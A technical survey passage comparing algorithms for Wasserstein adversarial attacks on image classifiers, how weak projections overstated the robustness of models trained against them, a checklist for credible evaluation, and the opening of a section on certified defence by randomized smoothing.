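Wu and colleagues measured the error on two random 20×20 images, a and b, each scaled to sum to 1. They projected b onto balls around a and used an exact linear-programming solver to compute the projected image's distance from a. The distance from a to b was 0.797, so a correct projection onto a ball of radius 0.5 lands on the edge, at distance 0.5. A ball of radius 1 already contains b, so a correct projection leaves b unchanged.

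| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distance after projection | 0.500 | 0.797 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, largest γ tried | 0.267 (28 rounds) | 0.356 (21 rounds) |
| Projected Sinkhorn, middle γ | 0.402 (44 rounds) | 0.498 (111 rounds) |
| Projected Sinkhorn, smallest γ that ran | 0.437 (205 rounds) | 0.555 (197 rounds) |
| Both algorithms of Wu and colleagues | 0.500 | 0.797 |

Points that should have landed at 0.5 landed between 0.267 and 0.437. A smaller γ helped but needed more rounds, and at γ = 0.00005 the computation failed numerically. The failure at radius 1 harms an attack more, because the method moved an image that was already within the budget towards the centre.

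This happens because the two terms being minimised trade off against each other. Suppose a gradient step changes each pixel of a uniform grey 784-pixel image by 0.001 of the total mass. Ignoring the step would add only ½ × 784 × 0.001², about 0.0004, to the distance term. Sending 2.5% of each pixel's mass to each of its four neighbours uses a budget of 0.1, leaves the interior of the image looking the same, and with γ = 1/1000 lowers the entropy term by about 0.0005. The two amounts are similar, so the projection discards much of the step to spread mass more evenly. If w is far outside the ball, the distance term is much larger and the entropy term matters less.

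This makes small gradient steps nearly useless. In a rough model, each step adds s to the distance from the original image, and the projection then keeps a fraction c of the total. The distance can never exceed cs/(1 − c), however many steps the attack takes. In the test with radius 1, the projection kept between 45% and 70% of the distance, which would put this limit between 0.8 and 2.3 step lengths.

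Real attacks behaved similarly. When Wu and colleagues ran projected Sinkhorn with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01, the classifier's accuracy barely fell. Steps of 0.1 and 1 made progress, but the loss fluctuated between iterations, which suggests the steps were too large to settle on a good solution.

### Constrained Sinkhorn

Hu and colleagues kept the entropy term and added the pixel range to the projection, since clipping afterwards can push an image over budget. In units where the image sums to 1, the brightest permitted pixel has the value r = 1/‖x‖₁, so the new constraint is zⱼ ≤ r for every pixel. Each pixel gets an extra price φⱼ ≥ 0 for this limit, and the projected image becomes

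zⱼ = wⱼ − γ(βⱼ + φⱼ).

The updates for α and ψ stay the same. For each pixel j, the algorithm first supposes that the pixel is at its limit, which gives

βⱼ = log r − log Σᵢ exp(αᵢ) Kᵢⱼ and φⱼ = (wⱼ − r)/γ − βⱼ.

If φⱼ is zero or positive, the supposition was right and both values are kept. If φⱼ is negative, the limit doesn't constrain the pixel, so φⱼ is set to 0 and βⱼ is computed from the Lambert formula. The printed pseudo-code mistakenly replaces negative values of φ with 0 before testing whether φ is negative, so the test never succeeds and the joint formula for a pixel at its limit is never used. The derivation in the paper's appendix has these steps in the right order.

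The extra constraint slows the method because the dual variables take more iterations to converge. Hu and colleagues recovered most of the lost time with a warm start, beginning each projection from the final dual variables of the previous one. Consecutive projections are similar, so these values are usually close to the solution. On the MNIST test set with one P100 graphics card, the attack of Wong and colleagues took 34 minutes. The constrained version took 78 minutes with a cold start and 38 with a warm start.

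The projection stops only when the budget and the total mass are both within the tolerances given earlier (1% of ε and 0.01). To save time in adversarial training, where slightly invalid images are acceptable, Hu and colleagues loosened both tolerances to 0.1.

They also changed the gradient step. Wong's group had used only the sign of the gradient, which changes every pixel by the same amount whether or not it matters to the classifier. Hu and colleagues used

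step = a · ∇L / max |∇L|,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and a is the largest change to any pixel. They set a to 0.06 of the image's total mass. For a digit whose pixels add up to 100, this is 6 units of intensity, against 0.1 in the earlier attack. The average budget needed to fool a standard MNIST model dropped from 0.460 to 0.135, with no increase in running time. Part of the gain probably comes from a larger step overcoming the inward pull of the entropy term, which the constrained version still has.

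### Dual projection

Wu and colleagues removed the image from the problem altogether. Any plan whose rows add up to x determines an altered image through its column sums, x′ⱼ = Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ, so the attack can look for the most harmful plan directly:

maximise over Π ≥ 0: L(θ, x′, y), subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i and Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ δ.

Here the image keeps its original brightness, and δ is ε times its pixel total. This form omits the upper limit on pixel values, which a separate step handles at the end. Its advantage is that only two simple constraints remain, both linear in Π.

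A gradient step on the plan takes little more computation than one on the image. Mass arriving at pixel j has the same effect on the classifier wherever it came from, so the gradient for Πᵢⱼ is the ordinary gradient for pixel j. Adding the step to the current plan gives a table G, which usually violates both constraints. The projection then finds the plan that satisfies both and is closest to G, compared entry by entry.

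Suppose for a moment that the price ψ of transport is known. The budget constraint then disappears from the problem, and each row can be handled alone. The rule is to subtract ψCᵢⱼ from each entry of G, then find the closest list of non-negative numbers that adds up to xᵢ. Such lists form a simplex, and projecting onto one has a well-known solution:

Πᵢⱼ = max(Gᵢⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ − τᵢ, 0),

with τᵢ chosen, after sorting the row, so that the row adds up to xᵢ.

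The only remaining unknown is the number ψ. Raising ψ lowers the plan's transport cost, so the algorithm can find it by bisection. It starts with a range certain to contain ψ, from 0 to (2 max |Gᵢⱼ| + max xᵢ) / (smallest nonzero cost), tries the midpoint, and keeps the upper half if the plan is over budget or the lower half if it is not.

The three-pixel row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) shows the procedure. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and brightening the middle pixel raises the loss, while brightening the other two has no effect. A gradient step of 0.4 from the plan that leaves all mass in place adds 0.4 to each entry in the middle column, so the rows of G are (0.5, 0.4, 0), (0, 0.7, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The upper limit for ψ is 2 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.9, and the search runs as follows.

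| ψ tried | Cost of the resulting plan | Next range for ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | 0 | 0 to 0.950 |
| 0.475 | 0 | 0 to 0.475 |
| 0.238 | 0.163 | 0.238 to 0.475 |
| 0.356 | 0.044 | 0.238 to 0.356 |
| 0.297 | 0.103 | 0.297 to 0.356 |

It converges to ψ = 0.3. After subtracting ψ times the transport cost, the first row of G is (0.5, 0.1, −0.6), and its projection is (0.45, 0.05, 0). The same steps turn the third row into (0, 0.05, 0.15). The plan moves 0.05 into the middle from each side, has a transport cost of exactly 0.1, and gives the image (0.45, 0.4, 0.15).

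Wu and colleagues first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto the two constraints in turn, but found it slow. Bisection halves the search range at each step. Because they divide the gradient by its largest entry, the starting range is usually 2 or 3 wide, and 15 halvings reduce it to about 0.0001. They recommend returning the plan for the upper end of the final range because that plan is always within budget.

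Sorting makes each trial take slightly more computation than a Sinkhorn round, on the order of nk² log k operations, but no entropy term distorts the result. The method is exact only in the sense that it finds the closest plan to G as precisely as the arithmetic allows. The attack around it is still a gradient search on a complicated loss and can miss the most harmful plan.

### Frank-Wolfe with a softened linear step

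The Frank-Wolfe method never leaves the allowed set, so it needs no projection. At each step it treats the loss as if it were linear, finds the best plan Π̂ under that assumption, and moves part of the way there:

new Π = (1 − η) Π + η Π̂, with η = 2/(t + 1) at step t.

A weighted average of two plans that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them, so every intermediate image is within budget.

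The work lies in finding Π̂. Write H for the negative of the gradient table, so that a low Hᵢⱼ marks a destination that raises the loss. The best plan minimises Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ within the budget. As before, a price ψ on transport separates the rows, and the price solves

maximise over ψ ≥ 0: −ψδ + Σᵢ xᵢ minⱼ (Hᵢⱼ + ψCᵢⱼ).

Bisection finds ψ easily, but ψ doesn't determine the plan. Wu and colleagues give an example with two pixels. One unit of mass starts at the first pixel, the budget is 0.5, and moving mass to the second has a transport cost of 1 per unit. Staying has H = 1 and moving has H = −1, so the attacker wants to move as much mass as the budget allows, which is half. The optimal ψ is 2, at which staying scores 1 and moving scores −1 + 2 = 1. Every split between the two pixels therefore has the same score, including moving everything, which takes twice the budget. A tiny rounding error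 can break the tie and move all the mass to the second pixel.

They remove the tie by adding γ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ to the linear problem. Each price then corresponds to exactly one plan, given by a softmin, a smoothed version of picking the smallest entry in each row:

Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ · exp(−(Hᵢⱼ + ψCᵢⱼ)/γ) / Σₘ exp(−(Hᵢₘ + ψCᵢₘ)/γ).

In the two-pixel example, ψ = 2 now correctly yields an even split. With γ = 0.001, the share of mass moved changes quickly with ψ, from 73% at 1.999 to 27% at 2.001, but bisection to within 0.0001 keeps it close to half. Wu and colleagues also tried finding ψ with Newton's method, which is faster when it works but sometimes failed to converge.

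The entropy term does less harm here than in projected Sinkhorn. With the gradient scaled to a maximum of 1 and γ = 0.001, a destination that scores 0.01 worse than the best one receives less than 0.01% as much mass. Lowering γ also slows Sinkhorn but not the bisection. In the master's thesis *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wu (2020) still classes the step as approximate, and Frank-Wolfe attacks were usually slightly weaker than those with dual projection.

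### Bringing pixels back into range

Neither of Wu and colleagues' algorithms limits how bright a pixel may become, and pixels can far exceed the allowed maximum. The table shows the results of their attacks on 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5. Distances are averages, and the other two columns show the worst case.

| Attack | Distance from the original | Brightest pixel (limit 1) | Mass above the limit |
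|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | 0.110 | 1.47 | 3.6% |
| Dual projection | 0.493 | 4.12 | 15.8% |
| Dual projection, corrected | 0.445 | 1.00 | below 0.0001% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 0.428 | 3.96 | 10.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe, corrected | 0.399 | 1.00 | below 0.0001% |

The correction is another projection of the plan, with the added constraint that no column may add up to more than 1. Each pixel j gets a price μⱼ ≥ 0 for receiving mass, and the row formula becomes

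Πᵢⱼ = max(Gᵢⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ − μⱼ − τᵢ, 0).

A single bisection can't find all the dual variables now that there are n + 1 of them, so the algorithm alternates between finding ψ by bisection with the μⱼ fixed and taking 10 or 20 gradient steps on the μⱼ with ψ fixed. It needs a few hundred rounds to get within about 0.001 of the pixel limit. That is too slow to run at every step of an attack, so Wu and colleagues apply it once, to the final plan.

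Leaving the correction to the end can ruin an attack that relies on very bright pixels. On an MNIST model trained against projected Sinkhorn attacks, corrected Frank-Wolfe left 4.8% of images correctly classified at ε = 0.1 and 39.6% at ε = 0.5. The model's true robustness cannot rise with the budget, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. Before correction, the same attack left 0.8% and 0.0%. Corrected dual projection left about 1% or less throughout, so the model was not robust at any of these budgets, and the higher accuracy under corrected Frank-Wolfe came from the correction weakening the attack.

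Constrained Sinkhorn avoids this particular problem by enforcing the limit at every step. Hu's and Wu's groups each compared their attacks with that of Wong's group but not with each other's, so it is unclear whose method finds stronger valid attacks.

### Running times

| Method | Cost of one inner round, k×k window | Inner rounds per gradient step | Source of approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | nk² | 33 to 116 | entropy term in the projection |
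| Constrained Sinkhorn | nk² | more than projected Sinkhorn from a cold start | entropy term in the projection |
| Dual projection | nk² log k | 15 | numerical tolerance only |
| Frank-Wolfe | nk² | 15 | entropy term in the linear step |

The round counts come from Wu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On a P100 card, a round of dual projection was five to seven times faster than a round of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about twice as fast on ImageNet, although the formulas suggest it should be slower. One reason is that Sinkhorn uses the Lambert function, which has no closed form and took between 26% and 32% of Sinkhorn's time on another card. On MNIST with γ = 1/1000, where Sinkhorn needed up to 92 rounds, dual projection is about 30 to 40 times faster per gradient step because its rounds are faster and it needs fewer of them.

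Frank-Wolfe rounds were another two to three times faster because they involve no sorting. These ratios depend on the hardware. On a 2080 Ti card, projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster per round than dual projection on ImageNet, but it still took at least twice as long as Frank-Wolfe.

Graphics cards handle sparse tables badly, so Wu and colleagues store the plan as a dense table with one row per pixel and k² columns, one for each position in the window. The card can then sort and sum the rows in parallel. Column sums are more awkward to compute, but the projection and the linear step don't need them because they work only on rows.

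### A flow-based attack and work from 2025

When the ground distance is L1, the flow of mass between adjacent pixels is a more compact description than the transport plan, with 1,512 entries for an MNIST digit. In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) run projected gradient descent on this flow and report that it takes much less computation.

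Some newer methods with "Wasserstein" in their names limit the total change across a set of images rather than how far intensity moves within each one, so their ε values cannot be compared with those of the four algorithms above. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) collects several altered versions of each image, which can come from almost any existing attack, and chooses how much of the dataset's probability to place on each version. Its Wasserstein limit applies to the change in the dataset as a whole. The training method in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) similarly computes a budget for a batch of images. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) does measure movement within a picture, but it searches pixel by pixel for an image as far from the original as possible, with no budget.

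### Choosing a method and recognising a failed attack

Dual projection is the best starting point for a robustness test. It uses nearly the whole budget, has no entropy constant to tune, and was usually the strongest attack in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. Frank-Wolfe suits adversarial training, where speed matters more. It is also a useful second attack in a robustness test, because an image counts as broken if either method finds a valid adversarial example. Constrained Sinkhorn is a useful addition for images with many white pixels, where correcting the range at the end changes the most. Projected Sinkhorn is now mainly useful for reproducing results from 2019.

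Step sizes don't transfer between methods, because they refer to different quantities. For dual projection, Wu and colleagues chose 0.1 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after trying powers of ten from 0.001 to 1. A step of 0.001 was too slow, and on the colour images 0.1 already made the loss erratic. Frank-Wolfe did well with its standard schedule, untuned. For constrained Sinkhorn, Hu and colleagues found that raising the step from 0.02 to 0.04 of the total mass strengthened the attack on MNIST, while raising it from 0.06 to 0.08 only added half an hour to a run of two and a half hours. With small budgets they reduced the step to ε/2, since moving far more mass than the budget allows just adds work to the projection.

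The entropy constant γ needs the most care in the two Sinkhorn methods. If it is too large, the attack blurs the image instead of fooling the classifier. Wong and colleagues found no adversarial examples with γ = 1 or 0.1, and almost none with 0.01. If it is too small, the Lambert update overflows, because its term exp(wⱼ/γ) exceeds the single-precision range once wⱼ/γ passes about 88. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues had numerical problems at γ = 1/1500 for the larger budgets and at 1/2000 for all of them. Larger images need a smaller γ, and on ImageNet usable values were around 1/100,000 to 1/200,000. A reasonable approach is to lower γ until overflow appears and then go back one setting. Frank-Wolfe worked with γ = 0.001 on all three datasets, provided the gradient was normalised.

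The window should be at least 5×5. Wong and colleagues found that attacks with a 3×3 window could not reduce the accuracy of one MNIST model, trained to withstand l∞ attacks, below 41%, even at a budget of 1.83. Results for larger windows differed little from one another.

An attack can fail without any error message, and high accuracy under attack then looks like robustness. The exact distance between each attacked image and its original, which the tester already needs for checking validity, also shows how much of the budget the attack used. In the test on 100 digits, projected Sinkhorn used an average of 0.110 out of a budget of 0.5, so its failures said little about what an attacker could do with the other 78%. (An attack that stops at its first success may leave budget unused for a good reason, so the check should focus on the images it failed to break.)

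A perturbation that outlines the objects in an image is another clue that the attack is probably over-regularised. Wong and colleagues saw such outlines and took them for a property of Wasserstein attacks, but Wu and colleagues reproduced them by raising γ. When every pixel spreads mass evenly to its neighbours, the exchanges cancel in flat areas and show up only at edges. With a small γ, the perturbations were sparse and moved mass at just a few pixels.

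Overflow usually produces undefined values in the output, and the affected images should count as untested, not as correctly classified. Lost mass shows up only in the pixel totals of the final image. The tester should also run the attack at several budgets. If accuracy rises as the budget grows, the search or the final correction has failed, and the lowest accuracy found at any smaller budget is a better upper bound on robustness at the larger one.

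## Measuring accuracy under attack and training against it

In 2020, two groups used better algorithms to attack the classifiers that had made training against Wasserstein attacks look fairly easy in 2019, and most of the classifiers' apparent resistance disappeared. All the accuracies below are for particular models from those two years.

### The results of 2019

Wong and colleagues tested projected Sinkhorn on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network. The network classified 94.7% of the unaltered test images correctly, and the attack cut this to 3% with a budget of 0.1. The accuracy of a second classifier, trained to be provably resistant to l∞ changes, fell only from 66% to 61%. A third, trained on their Wasserstein attacks, still classified 76% of the images correctly under attack.

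For each image, the attack starts with a small ball and enlarges it until the classifier makes a mistake or the search runs out of steps. The accuracy at any radius ε is the share of images that the classifier gets right without an attack and that the attack has not broken by that radius, so one run gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε. This curve can never rise, since a broken image stays broken. If the attack starts to fail, the curve just stops falling, which is easy to mistake for robustness.

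MNIST seemed harder to attack. When Hu and colleagues reran the 2019 attack on an ordinary MNIST classifier, it needed an average budget of 0.443 per image, enough to move almost half of a digit's ink by one pixel.

Taken at face value, these numbers suggested that MNIST classifiers had some natural resistance to Wasserstein attacks, that l∞ training carried over to them, and that adversarial training worked well. The two later groups did not publish results for the l∞-trained classifier, so 61% is still an upper bound on its accuracy under attack, measured with an attack now known to be weak.

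### What stronger attacks found

Wu and colleagues attacked undefended models with projected Sinkhorn and with their own two methods, dual projection and Frank-Wolfe. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger γ (the weight of the entropy term) is the value Wong and colleagues used.

| Model and budget | No attack | Sinkhorn, larger γ | Sinkhorn, smaller γ | Frank-Wolfe | Dual projection |
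|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9 | 78.0 | 58.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 98.9 | 40.1 | numerical failure | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 33.5 | 30.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 94.8 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 72.0 | 52.4 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

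An attack using dual projection reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 3.4% with a budget of 0.005. Wong and colleagues had needed a budget of 0.1, twenty times as large, to reach 3%.

The comparison even favours the older attack, because Wu's group had no efficient way to correct projected Sinkhorn's out-of-range pixels and left them in. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, it is fairer to compare projected Sinkhorn with the 42.6% accuracy under dual projection without the correction than with the corrected 63.4%.

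The ImageNet results come from testing a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on only the first 100 validation images. With 7 of 100 still correct, the accuracy over all images could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. The Sinkhorn attack may have been tested on a different sample, because 61.2% cannot be a share of 100 images and all the Sinkhorn figures match shares of 147. The gap between the attacks is far too large for a difference in samples to explain. A budget of 0.001 also allows more change to a large photograph than it seems to. If the photograph's 150,528 colour values average 0.5, the budget lets 75 units of intensity move by one pixel, compared with about 1.5 units on a CIFAR-10 image of the same brightness.

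Hu and colleagues attacked the models that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. To separate the effects of their two changes to the 2019 attack, they first added only the larger gradient step, then also replaced the gradient's sign with the full gradient. The MNIST budgets below are converted to the common unit. The CIFAR-10 budgets are the paper's product of ε and pixel count, with the probable ε in brackets.

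| Wong's trained model and budget | 2019 attack | Larger step | Larger step and full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.128 | 94 | 88 | 39 |
| MNIST, 0.255 | 91 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST, 0.638 | 83 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 (0.033) | 82 | 55 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 (0.065) | 81 | 23 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 (0.163) | 80 | 1 | 1 |

At the largest budgets, a bigger step alone is enough to fool the classifier on nearly every image. At small budgets, where an attacker has to choose carefully which pixels to change, using the full gradient accounts for most of the drop in accuracy on MNIST and about half of it on CIFAR-10. Together, the two changes cut the same classifier's measured accuracy from 82% to 20%. Wong and colleagues reported 76% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, but with these changes to the attack it falls to about 20% or less, however the units are converted.

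Neither group tested the other's attack, but both attacked a trained MNIST model from Wong's group, apparently the same one. Their reruns of the 2019 attack agree closely, with 94% of images still correctly classified at a budget of 0.128 in one paper and 95% at 0.1 in the other. The attack of Hu and colleagues left 39% correctly classified at 0.128, while dual projection left 1.1% at the smaller budget of 0.1, so dual projection was much stronger on this model. Hu's MNIST figures start at 100%, above the model's accuracy on clean images, so they may count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, but that would hardly change the comparison. The units for CIFAR-10 are too uncertain for a similar check.

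### Why a weak projection makes a model look robust

On the ordinary MNIST model, projected Sinkhorn reduced accuracy to 40.1% with a nominal budget of 0.5. Dual projection reduced it to the same level with a budget between 0.1 and 0.2. The Sinkhorn attack was thus only as strong as one with a third of its nominal budget or less, which fits the average distance of 0.110 that Wu and colleagues measured for its images.

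The mismatch was worse on CIFAR-10, where Sinkhorn at ε = 0.005 left more images correctly classified than dual projection at ε = 0.001, with either value of γ. A reader who takes ε literally in the 2019 curves will therefore credit the classifier with resisting perturbations that the attack never tried.

### Do the perturbations follow the shapes in an image?

Projected Sinkhorn tends to produce outlines of objects. Wong and colleagues saw these as a property of moving mass, while Wu and colleagues attribute them to heavy entropy regularisation.

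Their evidence is that, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Frank-Wolfe gave sparse perturbations with γ = 0.001 and outlines with much larger values of γ. Dual projection, which has no entropy term, also gave sparse perturbations.

A small calculation shows why outlines are associated with a weak attack. A long row of pixels has value 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right, and every pixel sends 10% of its mass to each neighbour. Away from the edge between bright and dark, each pixel receives exactly what it sends, so its value stays the same. At the edge, the last bright pixel drops to 0.74 and the first dark one rises to 0.26. For the three pixels on each side of the edge, this plan moves 0.6 units of mass by one pixel. Moving just 0.06 units across the edge would produce the same image, so nine tenths of the budget is wasted on exchanges that cancel.

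Wu's explanation is well supported because the same algorithm gives both patterns. The demonstration with projected Sinkhorn is less clear-cut. Wu's group ran it with small steps of 0.01 for 1,000 iterations to make the outlines visible, because the usual step of 0.1 often gave dense, blurry changes without clear outlines. They also normalised the gradient slightly differently from Wong's group. Still, outlines are not evidence that a Wasserstein attack follows the content of a picture, since the stronger attacks don't produce them.

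### Adversarial training as a procedure

Adversarial training with a Wasserstein attack requires choosing a budget for each stage, deciding how strictly to enforce it, and finding an attack fast enough to run on every batch. The finished model needs testing with a stronger attack and strict stopping rules.

The three groups chose very different budgets. Wong and colleagues varied the budget during training, between 0.1 and 2.1 on MNIST and between 0.01 and 0.38 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues raised it exponentially from 0.1 to 10, over 100 passes through the data on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues fixed it at 0.3 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10.

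A nominal budget of 10 can overstate how much an attack could change an image. If Hu's group used the usual unit and a 5×5 window, which limits every move to about 2.8 pixels, the budget stopped restricting the MNIST attack about three quarters of the way through the schedule. After that, only the window and the pixel range restricted it.

Training can also collapse if the budget is too large, as it did on MNIST when Wu's group tried 0.4 and 0.5. Starting with a small budget and raising it slowly might prevent this, but the schedules that did so used weaker attacks, so they don't show that it would work with Frank-Wolfe.

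Hu's group loosened the tolerance to 0.1 to speed up training. This allows an attack to use twice the intended budget at the start of their schedule, but to exceed it by only 1% at the end. Training with a small fixed budget should use a tolerance scaled to it, since an excess of 0.1 is twenty times a budget of 0.005.

Wu's group used Frank-Wolfe for the inner attack, with 40 steps per batch on MNIST and at most 30 on CIFAR-10. The flow-based attack of Wegel and colleagues could also be used. In their first experiments, with both attacks limited to 30 iterations, it took about 1/160 as long per image as the 2019 attack and produced perturbations about 1.2 times as large. That speed is attractive for training, but the 2019 attack is weak, and there are no training results to show whether the time saved is worthwhile.

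### What training achieved

The next table shows accuracy under dual projection, the strongest attack in most of these tests. Wong and colleagues trained their models on projected Sinkhorn attacks, and Wu's group trained theirs on Frank-Wolfe attacks.

| Model | No attack | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (budgets 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | | | | |
| ordinary training | 98.9 | 63.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
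| trained on Sinkhorn | 97.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| trained on Frank-Wolfe | 95.8 | 92.6 | 80.2 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (budgets 0.001, 0.003, 0.005) | | | | |
| ordinary training | 94.8 | 30.3 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| trained on Sinkhorn | 81.7 | 72.5 | 56.3 | 42.2 |
| trained on Frank-Wolfe | 82.6 | 76.8 | 67.0 | 56.8 |

On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, the Sinkhorn-trained model scored 95.0% under the attack it had trained on but only 1.1% under a different attack, against 63.4% for a model without adversarial training. Wu and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to the attack used in training. Hu's group suspect the same and compare it to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained on one-step l∞ attacks learns to defeat only those. Nobody has shown what the network learned in the Wasserstein case. A plausible guess is that it learned to cope with faint blurring, which is mostly what projected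 Sinkhorn produced.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Sinkhorn training raised accuracy at a budget of 0.005 from 3.4% to 42.2%, or to 41.2% under Frank-Wolfe, which was slightly stronger there. Training against a weak attack is therefore risky, but it can still improve robustness.

Frank-Wolfe training did better than Sinkhorn training on both datasets, and it also gave slightly higher accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10. Training at a budget of 0.3 also gave some protection against larger attacks, with 59.7% of digits still classified correctly at a budget of 0.5.

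Even these better models look stronger when tested only with the attack used to train them. Frank-Wolfe alone would have given 66.8% on MNIST at 0.5 and 62.6% on CIFAR-10 at 0.005, about 7 and 6 points above the 59.7% and 56.8% that Wu's group describe as accuracy against all three attacks. Those lower figures are each the lowest of three separate scores, so an attacker who tries all three attacks on each image and keeps whichever works could reduce accuracy further.

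Hu's group tested their own trained models with their own attack. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 92.8%, and accuracy under attack fell from 81% at a budget of 0.128 to 41% at 0.51 and 1% at 2.04. The model trained on Frank-Wolfe attacks is probably more robust, because it has higher clean accuracy and reached 59.7% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 under what seems to be a stronger attack.

Their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 52% at a product of 100, then to 43% at 200, and stayed there at 400, 800 and 1,600. True robustness is unlikely to stay level while the budget grows eightfold, and the same method had broken every image of Wong's CIFAR-10 model by 1,000. More likely, the attack's search stopped making progress. Varying the step between 0.02 and 0.08 changed the figure by only a point or two, so the 43% needs checking with a different kind of attack, such as dual projection.

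Hu's models scored lower than those of Wong and colleagues under the older, weaker attack with a large budget, and giving the network more capacity did not close the gap. This would be expected if Wong's models had specialised in the older attack, and it is a reason not to rank defences by their scores against a weak attack.

### Evaluations since 2020

No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run these attacks on a broad set of newer classifiers. The numbers above are therefore the best available for unsmoothed models, but they are weak evidence about networks built since.

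Recent robustness tests go beyond lp limits. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports accuracy under twelve attacks, including changes of colour, simulated snow, JPEG artefacts and elastic distortion, but no Wasserstein attack. The most similar attack it tests is StAdv, which bends an image by shifting pixels along a smooth field. Wu's group point out that a Wasserstein attack is less restricted, because it can split a pixel's mass and send the parts to different places. Results for StAdv can't replace results for a Wasserstein attack, because accuracy can differ widely between attacks. In the 2025 tests, a model trained against recolouring correctly classified 79% of recoloured images but 0.4% of images altered by StAdv.

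Recent work on shifts of a whole dataset does not show how models behave when an attacker moves intensity within an image. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* tests 18 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under dataset shifts, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* fine-tunes models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, against such shifts.

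### A checklist for a credible evaluation

- **Attack an undefended model first.** With a 5×5 window and L2 ground distance, dual projection should leave an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at roughly 3% to 4% for ε = 0.005. If a new implementation leaves 60%, the attack is at fault and its results on the defended model mean nothing.
- **Use an attack that played no part in the training.** Run both dual projection and Frank-Wolfe on every image.
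- **Check the final images.** Confirm their exact distance, total mass and pixel range, for failed attacks as well as successful ones.
- **Raise the budget until accuracy is near zero.** A plateau well above zero calls for another attack. So does a rise, such as the one from 82.7% to 90.5% that projected Sinkhorn with γ = 1/1500 gave on Wong's trained MNIST model between budgets of 0.3 and 0.5.
- **Tune the attack on the defended model.** Vary the step size, the number of steps and any entropy constant until accuracy stops falling, and publish the settings.
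- **Look at the images.** Wu notes that a large budget can change what a picture shows. If a 3 has become an 8, the classifier's new answer is not a mistake.
- **Report clean accuracy, the number of test images and the unit of ε.** A model that starts at 82% and one that starts at 95% can have the same accuracy under attack for quite different reasons.

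## Certifying by adding noise to the flow of mass

The main methods used in 2019 to certify classifiers against l∞ perturbations did not carry over to attacks that move an image's mass. Levine and Feizi solved this with randomized smoothing, adding noise to the flow of mass between neighbouring pixels. To their knowledge, theirs was the first certified defence against Wasserstein attacks.

### Why bounds on single pixels fail

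Many certification methods track ranges of values through a network. They start with an interval for each pixel, work out which values each unit in the first layer can take, and continue layer by layer to the final scores. An l∞ limit suits this approach because the intervals from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε describe the allowed set exactly.

Wong and colleagues found that the intervals become useless for a Wasserstein ball, because a small budget can empty or fill any single pixel. If a digit's pixel values add up to 100, a white pixel holds 1% of the mass. Moving all of that mass to a neighbour with room for it uses 0.01, a tenth of a budget of 0.1. Filling a black pixel from a white neighbour also uses 0.01, and the budget is large enough to fill it from a white pixel ten steps away. The interval for almost every pixel near the digit therefore runs from black to white.

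An attacker could not do this everywhere at once, since the budget is enough to empty only about ten white pixels. But the intervals bound each pixel separately, so together they also allow a blank image and drawings of other digits. No useful classifier gives all of these the same label, so the method certifies nothing.

Some provable defences need the largest value that a weighted sum of pixels can take within the allowed set. Wong and colleagues point out that a simplified version of projected Sinkhorn can compute this for a Wasserstein ball. But the same defences also need bounds on the network's ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They get those bounds from intervals, which leads to the same problem as before.

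Randomized smoothing only counts the labels the network assigns to noisy copies of an image, so it does not use bounds inside the network. It requires a representation of images in which the Wasserstein distance becomes an ordinary norm, so that a known guarantee for noise applies.

### Routing all transport through adjacent pixels

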